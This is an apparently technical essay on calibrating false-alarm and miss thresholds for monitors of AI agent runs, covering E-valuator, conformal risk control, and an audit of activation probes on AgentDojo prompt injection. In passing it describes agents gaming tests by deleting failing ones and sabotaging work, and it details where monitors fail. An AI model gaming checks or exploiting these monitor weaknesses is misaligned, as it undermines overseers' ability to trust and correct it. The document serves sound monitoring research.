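The software company has no function that should decrease while its agent fixes a bug, but it has a record of finished runs and can find out whether each patch worked. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) build a monitor from such a record. The monitor needs a success or failure label for each finished run and the scores that another model gives to the steps. An alarm is evidence that the run is heading for failure, so the operator can stop it before it uses more time and money.

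### Betting that a run will fail

The null hypothesis is that the run will end in success. In numbers, this means that its scores come from p₁, the distribution of scores in successful runs. The alternative is that they come from p₀, the distribution in failing runs. After every step, the monitor computes

M = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far),

which is how many times more probable these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.

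The gambler who bet on failed commands was already using a ratio of this kind. Suppose that 10% of scores in successful runs and 30% of scores in failing runs are suspicious, and that each score is independent of the others. Then a suspicious score multiplies M by 3 (30%/10%) and any other score multiplies it by 0.78 (70%/90%), the same factors that applied to the gambler's money. Real scores depend on one another, so the multiplier for each step has to use the probability of the new score given all the earlier ones. The same proof works. In a successful run, a score s occurs with probability p₁(s) and multiplies M by p₀(s)/p₁(s), so the expected multiplier is the sum of p₁(s) × p₀(s)/p₁(s) over all s, which simplifies to the sum of p₀(s) and equals 1. M is therefore an e-process, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 20 in at most 5% of successful runs.

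Many other bets would satisfy the same bound. Sadhuka and colleagues choose this one because on failing runs the logarithm of M has a higher expected value than under any other valid bet. In the example, log M grows by 0.154 per step on average, so it takes about 20 steps to climb from 0 to log 20. A gambler who expected suspicious scores in 20% of a failing run's steps instead of 30% would need about 24 steps, and one who expected 50% would need about 42. In general, another bet amounts to putting a different distribution q in the numerator. The growth it gives up is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p₀ and q, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is never negative. (The fastest average growth doesn't guarantee the most alarms in a run of only five steps, a point that matters below.)

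Because the null hypothesis is about the outcome, the guarantee depends on how the company labels outcomes. If it labels a run successful whenever all tests pass, a run in which the agent deletes the failing test counts as a success, and an alarm on that run counts as a false alarm. The company also can't easily check the false-alarm rate once the monitor is in use, because it doesn't learn whether a stopped run would have succeeded. To estimate the rate, it would have to let some runs continue after an alarm.

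### What an estimated ratio does to the guarantee

Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for a real agent, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from labelled runs. They train a separate classifier for each step. The one for step 3, for example, takes the first three scores of a run and outputs the probability that the run will succeed. Bayes' rule converts this probability into the ratio:

M = (probability of failure / probability of success) × (share of successful runs / share of failing runs).

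So M is the factor by which the scores have raised the odds of failure since the start of the run. Suppose 80% of the company's runs succeed, so the odds of failure start at 1 to 4. If the classifier estimates a 50% probability of failure after three steps, the odds are 1 to 1 and M is 4. M reaches 20 when the odds are 5 to 1, which is an 83% probability of failure.

Ville's inequality requires the expected multiplier on a successful run to be at most 1, and an estimated ratio may not meet this requirement. Suppose the company's sample of successful runs contained unusually few suspicious scores, so their estimated share is 8% instead of the true 10%. A suspicious score now multiplies M by 0.3/0.08 = 3.75 and any other score by 0.7/0.92 = 0.76. The expected multiplier on a successful run is 0.1 × 3.75 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 1.06, which is above 1. The probability that a successful run reaches 20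 within 24 steps rises from 2.3% to 5.6%, which exceeds the 5% limit, and longer runs have more chances to reach 20.

Sadhuka and colleagues ran into this problem with chess. They monitored games from the website Lichess, scored each position with the chess program Stockfish, and treated a win for White as the null hypothesis. With a threshold of 1/α, false alarms exceeded the limit when α was low. They attribute this to errors in the estimated ratio for long games, which often have more than 50 moves.

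### A threshold from finished runs

The repair keeps the estimated ratio but chooses the threshold from data. A run gets an alarm exactly when its maximum M reaches the threshold, so the company can reduce each run to that one number. The per-run false-alarm rate is the probability that a successful run's maximum M reaches the threshold. It no longer matters how the steps depend on one another or whether the ratio is accurate, but the runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as the runs the monitor will be used on.

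E-valuator keeps some labelled runs out of classifier training and uses them for calibration. It sorts the maxima of the n successful calibration runs from lowest to highest and uses the k-th, an order statistic, as the threshold. Let q be the level that a successful run's maximum exceeds with probability α. A threshold below q is too low, and the k-th maximum is below q only if at least k of the n maxima are. Each maximum is below q with probability 1 − α, so the chance of choosing too low a threshold is the probability of at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α. E-valuator picks the smallest k for which this chance is at most δ, a tolerance that the operator sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration runs then give a threshold whose false-alarm rate is at most α.

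For the company's 99 clean runs, with α and δ both at 5%, k is 98, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. The chance that this threshold is too low is 3.9%, compared with 12.2% for the third-highest maximum.

The most cautious choice is the highest maximum of all. It is too low only if all n maxima are below q, which has a probability of (1 − α)^n. If that is still more than δ, none of the lower maxima can do better, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. Setting (1 − α)^n ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the minimum number of successful runs:

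n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At α = δ = 5% the right-hand side is 58.4, so the company needs 59 successful runs. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% with the same δ, it needs 299.

Statisticians worked out this rule well before anyone monitored AI agents. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) uses an order statistic as the threshold for an estimated density ratio. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the binomial calculation for any classifier that produces a score, with medical diagnosis as a main application.

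Tong and colleagues classify an item as positive only if its score is above the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues also trigger an alarm when M equals the threshold, so their bound holds only if exact ties have zero probability. Suppose the scores are so coarse that 30% of successful runs have a maximum score of exactly 6, and no successful run scores higher. The threshold will almost certainly be 6. An alarm at 6 or above would then interrupt 30% of successful runs, while an alarm only above 6 would interrupt none.

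The guarantee allows for both an unrepresentative calibration set and a false alarm on the current run. The *E-valuator* page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, describes how the published code combines both risks into one limit. For a 5% limit, the code sets α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which raises the minimum to 116 successful runs. By default, it also uses only half of the calibration runs for the threshold, because the classifiers need the other half. A company whose agent succeeds 80% of the time therefore needs about 290 labelled runs. If it has fewer, the code warns the user and sets the threshold to infinity, so the guarantee still holds, but only because the monitor never raises an alarm.

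### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions with three agents. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools such as search. After each tool call, the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 read the run and estimated the probability of success. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, solved problems by reasoning step by step. A process reward model, which is trained to judge the individual steps of a solution, scored its runs. The researchers calibrated on a fifth of each dataset, tested on the rest and repeated this for 50 random splits.

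They compared E-valuator with two simpler alarms. The "raw verifier" treats the score as a probability of success and stops the run when it drops below α. The "calibrated verifier" does the same after adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies. Neither rule controls the false-alarm rate, for the same reason that the company's perfectly calibrated scores led to false alarms on 25.7% of good runs. They also tested a stricter cutoff for M at every step, to correct for the number of steps. It kept false alarms within the limit but was even more cautious than the 1/α threshold.

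On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several pieces of information, the results for a limit of 50% were as follows.

| Alarm rule | False-alarm rate per run | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, order-statistic threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |
| Calibrated verifier | 61% | 84% |

The table shows how the rules differ, but few operators would accept a limit of 50%. Stopping half of all runs at random would meet it and catch half of the failing runs. The calibrated verifier caught the most failing runs but broke the limit. The raw verifier also broke it on HotpotQA when the limit was above 40%. The 1/α threshold used less than half of the false alarms it was allowed, because Ville's inequality covers runs of any length and these runs averaged 4.7 steps. On MedQA, a set of medical questions where runs averaged 2.4 steps, the same threshold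 gave false alarms on 4.5% of successful runs at a limit of 50%. The order-statistic threshold recovers the unused allowance because it is calculated from runs of the lengths that actually occur.

Detection comes with so many false alarms because the scores are weak. Across the six datasets, their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing.

Stopping runs early saved some computation but lost some correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 58% of the problems in the MATH dataset when every run was allowed to finish. When E-valuator stopped runs at the alarm, the model solved 50%, about one-seventh fewer, and generated 81% as much text. With the raw or calibrated verifier, the model had to generate more than 95% as much text as in the full runs to reach the same number of correct answers.

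Sadhuka and colleagues report that a couple of hundred labelled runs were enough to keep false alarms within the limit. With 50 labelled MATH runs, E-valuator sometimes exceeded it. If half of those 50 are used to set the threshold and 58% of that half succeed, that leaves about 15 successful runs. By the minimum-sample formula, 15 runs are too few to guarantee a limit below 18% at δ = 5%.

### One threshold on the raw score

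The order-statistic guarantee doesn't depend on any property of the ratio M. It would hold for any number computed from a run's scores, including the most suspicious score, so only better detection can justify using the ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use the ratio. In its monitor, a high score means the output looks safe, and the alarm goes off the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold λ. A run gets an alarm if and only if its lowest score is below λ, so a single number again represents the whole run.

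They choose λ in two ways. The first is conformal risk control, a method Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It tries out thresholds on n successful calibration runs and takes the highest one for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, this permits four false alarms.

To see why this works, suppose the company already had the next successful run and chose λ′ as the highest threshold at which at most 5% of all n + 1 runs get an alarm. Because the runs are exchangeable, the next run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it gets an alarm with probability at most 5%. The company doesn't have that run yet, so conformal risk control counts it as a false alarm, which is the worst case. This is why there is a 1 in the numerator. A threshold that meets the 5% limit with this extra false alarm can't be higher than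 λ′, and lowering a threshold never adds false alarms, so the 5% bound still holds.

The method also works for errors that come in degrees. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of a gut polyp that an image model fails to mark. The last step of the proof requires that the loss never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. A company's total cost breaks this condition, because lowering the threshold saves engineers' time at first but then lets sabotage through. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that break the condition by separating the proof into two parts. The first part shows that the condition makes the chosen setting stable when one item is added to or removed from the data, and the second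 shows that this stability controls the error.

Conformal risk control bounds an average over both the next case and the calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If a thousand companies each drew their own 99 runs and set their own threshold, their false-alarm rates would average at most 5%, but many companies could have a higher rate. In the polyp experiment, with a limit of 10%, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the images, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must have exceeded 10%, although some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

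Like E-valuator's order statistic, Schirmer and colleagues' second way of choosing λ gives a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. For each threshold, they use a general-purpose formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, to calculate an upper confidence bound that the true false-alarm rate exceeds with probability at most δ. They then take the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The table compares the rules for 99 successful runs, with α and δ at 5% and no ties.

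| Rule | False alarms tolerated in the 99 runs | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5% | 44% |
| Order statistic | 1 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0 | 1% | 0.6% |

Tong and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. They drew 1,000 datasets and for each one chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed error at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error below 5%.

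A company that calibrates one monitor and then uses it for a year depends on how that one calibration turned out, and a good average across other companies' calibrations won't help it. It should prefer one of the stricter rules if it can tolerate missing more bad runs. A guarantee on the average makes more sense for a company that recalibrates every week or runs hundreds of separately calibrated monitors. The average is also hard to confirm by experiment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that its robot monitor did not exactly meet its limit because the researchers could run only a few repetitions with different random seeds.

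Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold does not account for the possibility that normal scores change during a run. Some robot monitors allow for such changes by varying the threshold from step to step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor whose threshold comes from the scores of successful runs at each step. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) explains that the average score at each step determines the shape of the threshold curve, the spread of the scores determines its width, and the largest deviations of the successful runs determine its height. Each run still contributes one number, its largest deviation, so the argument from ranks still applies.

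### The two monitors on the same data

Schirmer and colleagues gave their two thresholds and both versions of E-valuator the same scores and calibration runs, and tried limits from 5% to 50%. In the first test, they monitored two models on MATH problems: Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, a small model that solves 26%. A process reward model provided the scores. The second test used harmful output from two datasets. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, people try to provoke a language model into harmful replies over several turns, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored the conversations. FineHarm contains single responses, which were scored by a classifier trained on that dataset to detect harm as the text is generated.

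Every monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit except E-valuator with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues don't explain this, but the formula for M may. Only 26% of Mistral's runs succeed, so the odds of failure start at almost 3 to 1. For M to reach 20, the threshold at a 5% limit, those odds must rise to 57 to 1, so the classifier has to estimate a 1.7% probability of success. Telling a true 1.7% from a true 4% would take a lot of data, and an error of that size changes M by more than a factor of two. For Claude, the odds of failure start at 1 to 9, so M reaches 20 at a 69% probability of failure, where classifiers are easier to check. Looser limits require a less extreme probability for Mistral, which is consistent with the violations occurring only at 5% and 10%.

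No monitor had the highest detection rate on every dataset. On the MATH problems, the 1/α version caught the most wrong solutions at low limits, but it exceeded those limits. E-valuator with the order-statistic threshold and the single threshold with an upper confidence bound give the same kind of guarantee, and they caught about the same number. Conformal risk control caught more than the upper confidence bound, as expected from its weaker guarantee. The order-statistic version of E-valuator had the highest detection rate on the red-teaming conversations, and the single thresholds had the highest on FineHarm.

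The single thresholds raised their alarms earlier. On the MATH problems they stopped wrong solutions about halfway through, while the E-valuator versions took much longer. Part of that difference could come from how Schirmer and colleagues measure delay. They divide the step of the alarm by the length of the run and average this over the bad runs that the monitor caught. Suppose one monitor catches 60 of 100 bad runs, all at the halfway point. Another catches the same 60 at the same point, plus 20 more at the very last step. The second monitor's average delay is 62.5% of a run against 50% for the first, although it was never later on any run. If a missed run counted as a delay of 100%, both would average 70%. Averaging over only the runs that all monitors caught would show how much of the difference is real.

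### How much detection a single threshold gives up

Sadhuka and colleagues report that, for every false-alarm limit and dataset they tried, E-valuator with its order-statistic threshold caught more failing runs than any other method that stayed within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues call the single threshold competitive. The two groups probably disagree mainly because they define a simple threshold differently. The raw and calibrated verifiers stop a run when the predicted probability of success drops below α, a rule that can produce almost any false-alarm rate. If the rate is low, these alarms miss failures that a better-chosen threshold on the same scores would catch. If it exceeds the limit, they are excluded from the comparison.

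On HotpotQA, the calibrated verifier raised false alarms on 61% of successful runs and caught 84% of failing ones, while E-valuator raised false alarms on 48% and caught 81%. Switching the calibrated verifier off for a random 21% of runs would lower its rates to 48% and 66%. E-valuator's advantage at equal false-alarm rates is therefore at most roughly 15 percentage points. It could be much smaller, because a stricter threshold usually reduces detection less than switching the monitor off at random. The published code now includes a fairer comparison, listed on PyPI as the "PAC verifier", which applies the order-statistic method to the raw scores.

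Even against a properly chosen single threshold, E-valuator could have an advantage on some datasets because of the form of the scores. On HotpotQA and MedQA, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote its probabilities as text, and a language model that does this tends to repeat a few round numbers. Suppose the lowest score is 0.2 in 12% of successful runs and 0.3 in another 30%. If the false-alarm rate may not exceed 40%, a single threshold can stop the first group but not both, which would total 42%. Its false-alarm rate is then only 12%, and it misses failures it could have caught at a rate closer to the limit. E-valuator combines all the scores of a run, which breaks many of the ties. Schirmer and colleagues' experiments used probabilities read directly from a model's output, where ties are rare.

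Another possibility is that accumulating evidence helps most when each score is weak, since a single score is enough if a process reward model scores a wrong step near zero. Schirmer and colleagues' results offer mixed support. E-valuator led on the red-teaming conversations, where detection stayed below 80%, and trailed on FineHarm, where detection was close to 100%. However, they also replaced the process reward model for Mistral with a much weaker signal, the probability that Mistral itself gave to the least likely word fragment in each step. At a limit of about 30%, this change of score made a far bigger difference than the choice of alarm rule. Detection fell from over 90% to around 50% for all four monitors, including E-valuator, so accumulating evidence did not make up for the weaker score.

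Short runs and small calibration sets also put E-valuator at a disadvantage. Its ratio can accumulate little evidence over five steps, and its classifiers use half of the calibration runs, while a single threshold can use all of them. It would make sense for the coding company to try the single threshold first and add the ratio only if it catches more bad runs at the same false-alarm rate.

### Bounding missed detections

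Everything so far limits false alarms and leaves detection to the quality of the scores. An operator who worries more about missed failures can exchange the roles of the two groups. Schirmer and colleagues do this by calibrating on failing runs. They take the lowest threshold λ for which

(missed failing runs + 1) / (failing runs + 1) ≤ α.

This monitor raises the fewest alarms while still meeting the limit on missed detections. On the MATH problems, it kept missed detections at the intended level. When the limit was strict, it often raised false alarms, more so for Claude than for Mistral.

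Sequential tests such as E-valuator can also control the rate of missed failures instead of the false-alarm rate, although Schirmer and colleagues write that they can control only the latter. Sadhuka and colleagues do use the test only to control false alarms. To limit missed failures, the company could take the maximum M of each of 99 failing calibration runs and set the threshold at the second-lowest of these values. By the same binomial calculation as before, there is a 3.9% chance that more than 5% of failing runs would stay below the threshold.

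It could also swap the hypotheses in the bet itself. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, the gambler's money is 1/M, and the monitor clears the run once the money reaches 20. If the ratio is exact, at most 5% of failing runs are ever cleared. This is awkward to turn into an alarm, because a run that hasn't been cleared yet may still be cleared later. The monitor has to wait until the end of the run to raise the alarm, when stopping the agent no longer saves anything.

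All these versions need labelled examples of the bad behaviour, because successful runs don't show how failing ones score. If an agent's sabotage produced exactly the same scores as honest work, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only 5% of the sabotage, and no number of clean runs would reveal the problem.

The minimum-sample formula now applies to failing runs. At α = δ = 5%, the company needs 59 of them. If the agent fails one task in ten, the company would have to label about 590 runs to get them. If the failure is deleting a test, and this happens in one run in a thousand, it would have to label about 59,000. It could instead instruct the agent to delete tests and use those runs for calibration, but the bound would then apply to staged deletions. An agent that deletes a test unprompted may do it differently and get different scores.

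Engineers in other fields can collect the bad cases more easily. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) bounds the miss rate of a camera-based alarm, for which pictures of fires are available. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the miss rate of a monitor that signals when a machine's controller should switch to a safe fallback plan. Its bound includes a penalty for differences between calibration and use, based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An operator would need to measure this distance to know how far to trust the bound, and that requires knowing the distribution of runs in use.

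It may also be impossible to meet a limit on false alarms and a limit on misses together. On HotpotQA, E-valuator missed 19% of failing runs even with false alarms on 48% of successful ones, so no threshold on the same M could have kept both rates at 5%. The robot monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* checks each candidate threshold against a limit on false alarms and a limit on failures that it doesn't catch early. If no candidate passes both checks, the method sets no threshold.

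## Certified thresholds on new agent tasks: an audit of activation monitors

The guarantee behind E-valuator's threshold holds if the runs monitored in use come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Sadhuka and colleagues ensured this by splitting each dataset at random. The software company can't do that, because it calibrates on last month's bug reports and will use the monitor on next month's. In an experiment closer to the company's situation, Gao set thresholds with the same kind of guarantee, fixed them, and applied them once to held-out tests, two of which consisted of new agent tasks.

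Gao had required a monitor to catch at least 80% of the bad units at false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and none of the monitors in the main comparison did so at either limit. One setting had too little calibration data to set a threshold, in others the scores were too weak, and in one the false-alarm rate was about twice the limit.

### Four settings and one test each

At each layer, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from them. Reading activations takes very little extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. Gao compared probes with classifiers that used only the text available at the same moment, and with combinations of the two.

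| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure (MUP) | Whether a message to a model concerns a high-stakes situation | One message |
| LASR | Whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instruction | One security case, attempted ten times |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail its task, before each action in the browser | One task template |

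Only the last two settings involve agents. In AgentDojo, an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B works on a user's request and reads a tool result in which an attacker has hidden an instruction (prompt injection). The monitor reads the agent's activations just before the agent's next action. In ST-WebAgentBench, the tasks take place in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customers. A template is a task pattern that several runs share.

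For AgentDojo, Gao used 345 security cases for training, 119 for calibration and 119 for testing, with no user request appearing in more than one group. Before generating any test runs, Gao fixed the layer, the method for condensing its activations, the text features, the random seeds and the rule for choosing thresholds. The agent then made each of the 1,190 test attempts once. Twenty-five did not finish, and Gao kept them in the record without replacing them.

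Fixing the choices beforehand keeps the proof valid, because the proof treats the scoring method as given and the calibration runs as a random sample. Suppose the company tried 20 layers and kept the one with the fewest high scores among its clean calibration runs. Some layers would look good on those runs by luck, and the resulting threshold would be too low for later runs. Choosing a layer by its test results would likewise make the measured rates too optimistic.

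Gao afterwards corrected the code to raise an alarm only when a score is higher than the threshold. The original code also raised one when the two were equal, which can break the guarantee if scores are tied. No test score equalled its threshold, so no decision changed. The MUP and LASR tests are less strict than the other two because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks. In addition, 207 of the 969 requests in LASR's published test set also appear in the training data, though leaving them out lowers the combined monitor's detection rate by only about one percentage point.

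### Support: enough clean units to set a threshold

Gao takes the highest harmless score from each clean calibration unit and sorts these maxima. Gao then uses the same binomial calculation as E-valuator to find the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence.

| Setting | Clean calibration units | Threshold for a 5% limit | Threshold for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
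| MUP | 69 | Highest score | 3rd highest |
| LASR | 372 | 12th highest | 28th highest |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2nd highest | 5th highest |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | None | None |

The guarantee requires at least 59 clean units to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, and at least 29 to limit it to 10%. ST-WebAgentBench had 23, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 0%, which Gao doesn't count as a success.

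Whether 23 units are too few depends on the guarantee the operator wants. Setting the threshold at the highest of 23 clean scores gives a false-alarm rate of 1/24, or 4.2%, on average over calibration sets, so conformal risk control would have accepted this threshold for a 5% limit. But a single calibration set of this size has a 31% chance of producing a rate above 5% and a 9% chance of producing one above 10%. The lowest limit that 23 units can support with 95% confidence is 12.2%.

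A small calibration set can also force the threshold to be higher than necessary. With 69 clean units, the only permitted threshold for a 5% limit is the highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.4% on average. In the test, the three MUP monitors had rates between 0.3% and 1.0%, well below the limit, so they probably missed bad units that a lower threshold would have caught.

### Ten retries of one task

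ST-WebAgentBench had too few clean units, even though its test set alone contains 2,237 scored steps. The AgentDojo calibration set has 670 scored attempts but only 100 clean cases. Counting attempts instead of cases would wrongly allow a much lower threshold.

Suppose the company calibrates on six bug reports and lets its agent attempt each one ten times without misbehaving. That gives 60 clean runs, one more than the minimum for a 5% limit. Suppose also that one bug report in ten involves odd files that make every attempt look suspicious. The chance that none of the six reports involves such files is 0.9^6, or 53%. In that case, the company would set its threshold too low, and clean runs on a tenth of its later bug reports would set off alarms. With 60 different reports, the chance of missing the odd files would be only 0.9^60, or 0.2%. Retrying the same task doesn't show how much the agent's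 behaviour varies between tasks, which is what the company needs to know.

Gao therefore treats all ten attempts at a case as one unit. A case counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt scores above the threshold, and as a detection if any harmful attempt does. Of the 82 test cases that the monitor could score, 31 contained both harmless and harmful attempts, so they count towards both the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

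The number of attempts per case also affects the detection rate. In a later reanalysis, Gao used only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted. With more harmless attempts per case, one is more likely to get an unusually high score, and the threshold has to rise above most of these high scores. But the single-attempt results depended heavily on which of the ten attempts Gao used. At the 10% limit, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%.

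### Separation: high AUROC, few detections

Most of the monitors had a high AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Their detection rates at thresholds with a guarantee were less impressive.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 5% limit | Detection at 5% limit | False alarms at 10% limit | Detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
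| MUP, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| MUP, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last word fragment | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
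| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Monitors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in detection. On MUP, adding activations to the text raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2%.

The AgentDojo monitor that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 bad cases. This can happen if 8% of clean runs score above every bad run and the other 92% score below every bad run. A random bad run then outscores a random clean run 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows at most 5% false alarms has to lie among the scores of the top 8% of clean runs, which is too high to catch any bad run.

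Part of the gap in AgentDojo probably arises because Gao computed the AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts but the detection rate over cases, where the highest of up to ten harmless scores matters. The other AgentDojo monitors have per-case AUROCs close to 0.8.

A probe can improve as an alarm while its AUROC gets worse, because only the highest clean scores affect a low false-alarm rate. Gao trained a LASR probe to rank well only where false alarms are at most 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This example illustrates the effect, but the method is not recommended because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

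More calibration data would not have fixed LASR's poor result at the 5% limit, because the scores of accepted and refused requests overlap too much. Gao also tried an ordinary 5% threshold, without the safety margin that 95% confidence requires, and the activation monitor still caught only 74.8% of the refusals.

### Transport: a 10% limit and a 20% false-alarm rate

None of these detection rates shows that an assumption failed. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so all its assumptions can hold for a monitor that catches nothing. A false-alarm rate well above the limit, however, means either bad luck or a false assumption.

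On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% false-alarm limit came with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. In the test, the monitor that read activations at the last word fragment raised false alarms on 14 of 75 clean cases (18.7%). The text monitor and the combined monitor each raised false alarms on 15 (20.0%).

Gao calculated how likely 14 or more false alarms would be if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The 100 clean calibration cases and 75 clean test cases would then form one group of 175 in random order. The threshold was the fifth-highest calibration score, so 14 or more test cases can exceed it only if at least 14 of the group's 18 highest scores come from test cases. About 8 would be expected, because test cases make up 43% of the group. The probability of 14 or more is 0.17%. This already allows for an unlucky calibration set,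 because the calculation shuffles calibration and test cases together.

Gao concludes that the two sets of cases differ in distribution, although the agent, the monitor and the threshold stayed the same. Another sign of a difference is that the agent reached the monitored moment in 103 of the 119 calibration cases but only 82 of the 119 test cases. The change did not raise every score, since the monitor with averaged activations had no false alarms on the same cases.

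The figure of 1 in 570 also assumes that cases are independent. AgentDojo builds its security cases by pairing users' requests with attackers' instructions, so several cases can share a request. If a few odd requests caused most of the 14 alarms, the result would be less surprising, and the request would have been a better unit of analysis than the case. The guarantee also depends on independence, so one of its assumptions would then be false.

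The company could repeat this calculation only after engineers had checked a batch of new runs, and by then the false alarms would already have happened. To notice the problem sooner, it would need a test that can detect a shift in the data without labels.

### A pooled rate can hide a bad group

A false-alarm rate can be within its limit overall and far above it for some users. Suppose 95% of the company's clean runs come from teams where the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the other 5% come from a team where the rate is 60%. The pooled rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. This is below the 5% limit the company promised, but one team's engineers have to deal with alarms on most of their clean runs.

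AgentDojo groups its test cases into four suites, one of which simulates the messaging service Slack. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised two false alarms, both among the 14 clean cases in the Slack suite. Its false alarm rate was therefore 14.3% in that suite, compared with 2.7% overall. The two bad cases it caught were also in the Slack suite, so the monitor may give higher scores there. Two false alarms are weak evidence for this. If they had fallen on clean cases at random, both would have been in the Slack suite 3.3% of the time, and the exact 95% interval for the suite's false alarm rate is 1.8% to 42.8%.

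A separate guarantee for each group requires much more data. To be 95% confident that the limits hold for all four groups, the company could divide the 5% risk of error equally among them. It would then need 86 clean units per group for a 5% limit, or 344 in total. Gao had 100 clean units for AgentDojo and reports the differences between suites without claiming to control them.

### How far the audit's results reach

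Gao is the audit's only author. Other researchers can recompute its figures from the saved scores, but they can't rerun the agents from those files. Gao had required at least 40 bad test cases for AgentDojo and 29 clean test templates for ST-WebAgentBench but ended up with 38 and 28, so both tests were too small to approve a monitor under the audit's own rules.

The small samples also leave the measured rates uncertain. For 14 false alarms in 75 cases, the exact 95% interval is 10.6% to 29.3%, and a monitor that catches 0 of 38 bad cases could have a true detection rate of up to 9%. The AgentDojo test covered only one type of attack, and both agent tests used one layer of the same small model. Better probes on larger models might separate good cases from bad ones much more clearly. Gao didn't choose the four settings at random, so we can't infer from them how often activation monitors fail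 in general.

### Monitors that never raise an alarm

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a monitor on far more agent runs. After each step, the monitor reads the written record of the run so far and estimates the risk that the run will fail within the next few steps. The threshold is set using the highest score from each successful calibration run, so that false alarms occur on at most 10% of successful runs, on average over calibration sets. The table gives results for a version that looks three steps ahead, averaged over three trained copies. Alarms at the last step don't count. "Run remaining" is the share of a failing run still to come at the alarm, with missed runs counted as zero.

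| Benchmark | Successful calibration runs | False alarms per run | Detection rate | Run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 136 | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 718 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 301 | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 1,111 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |

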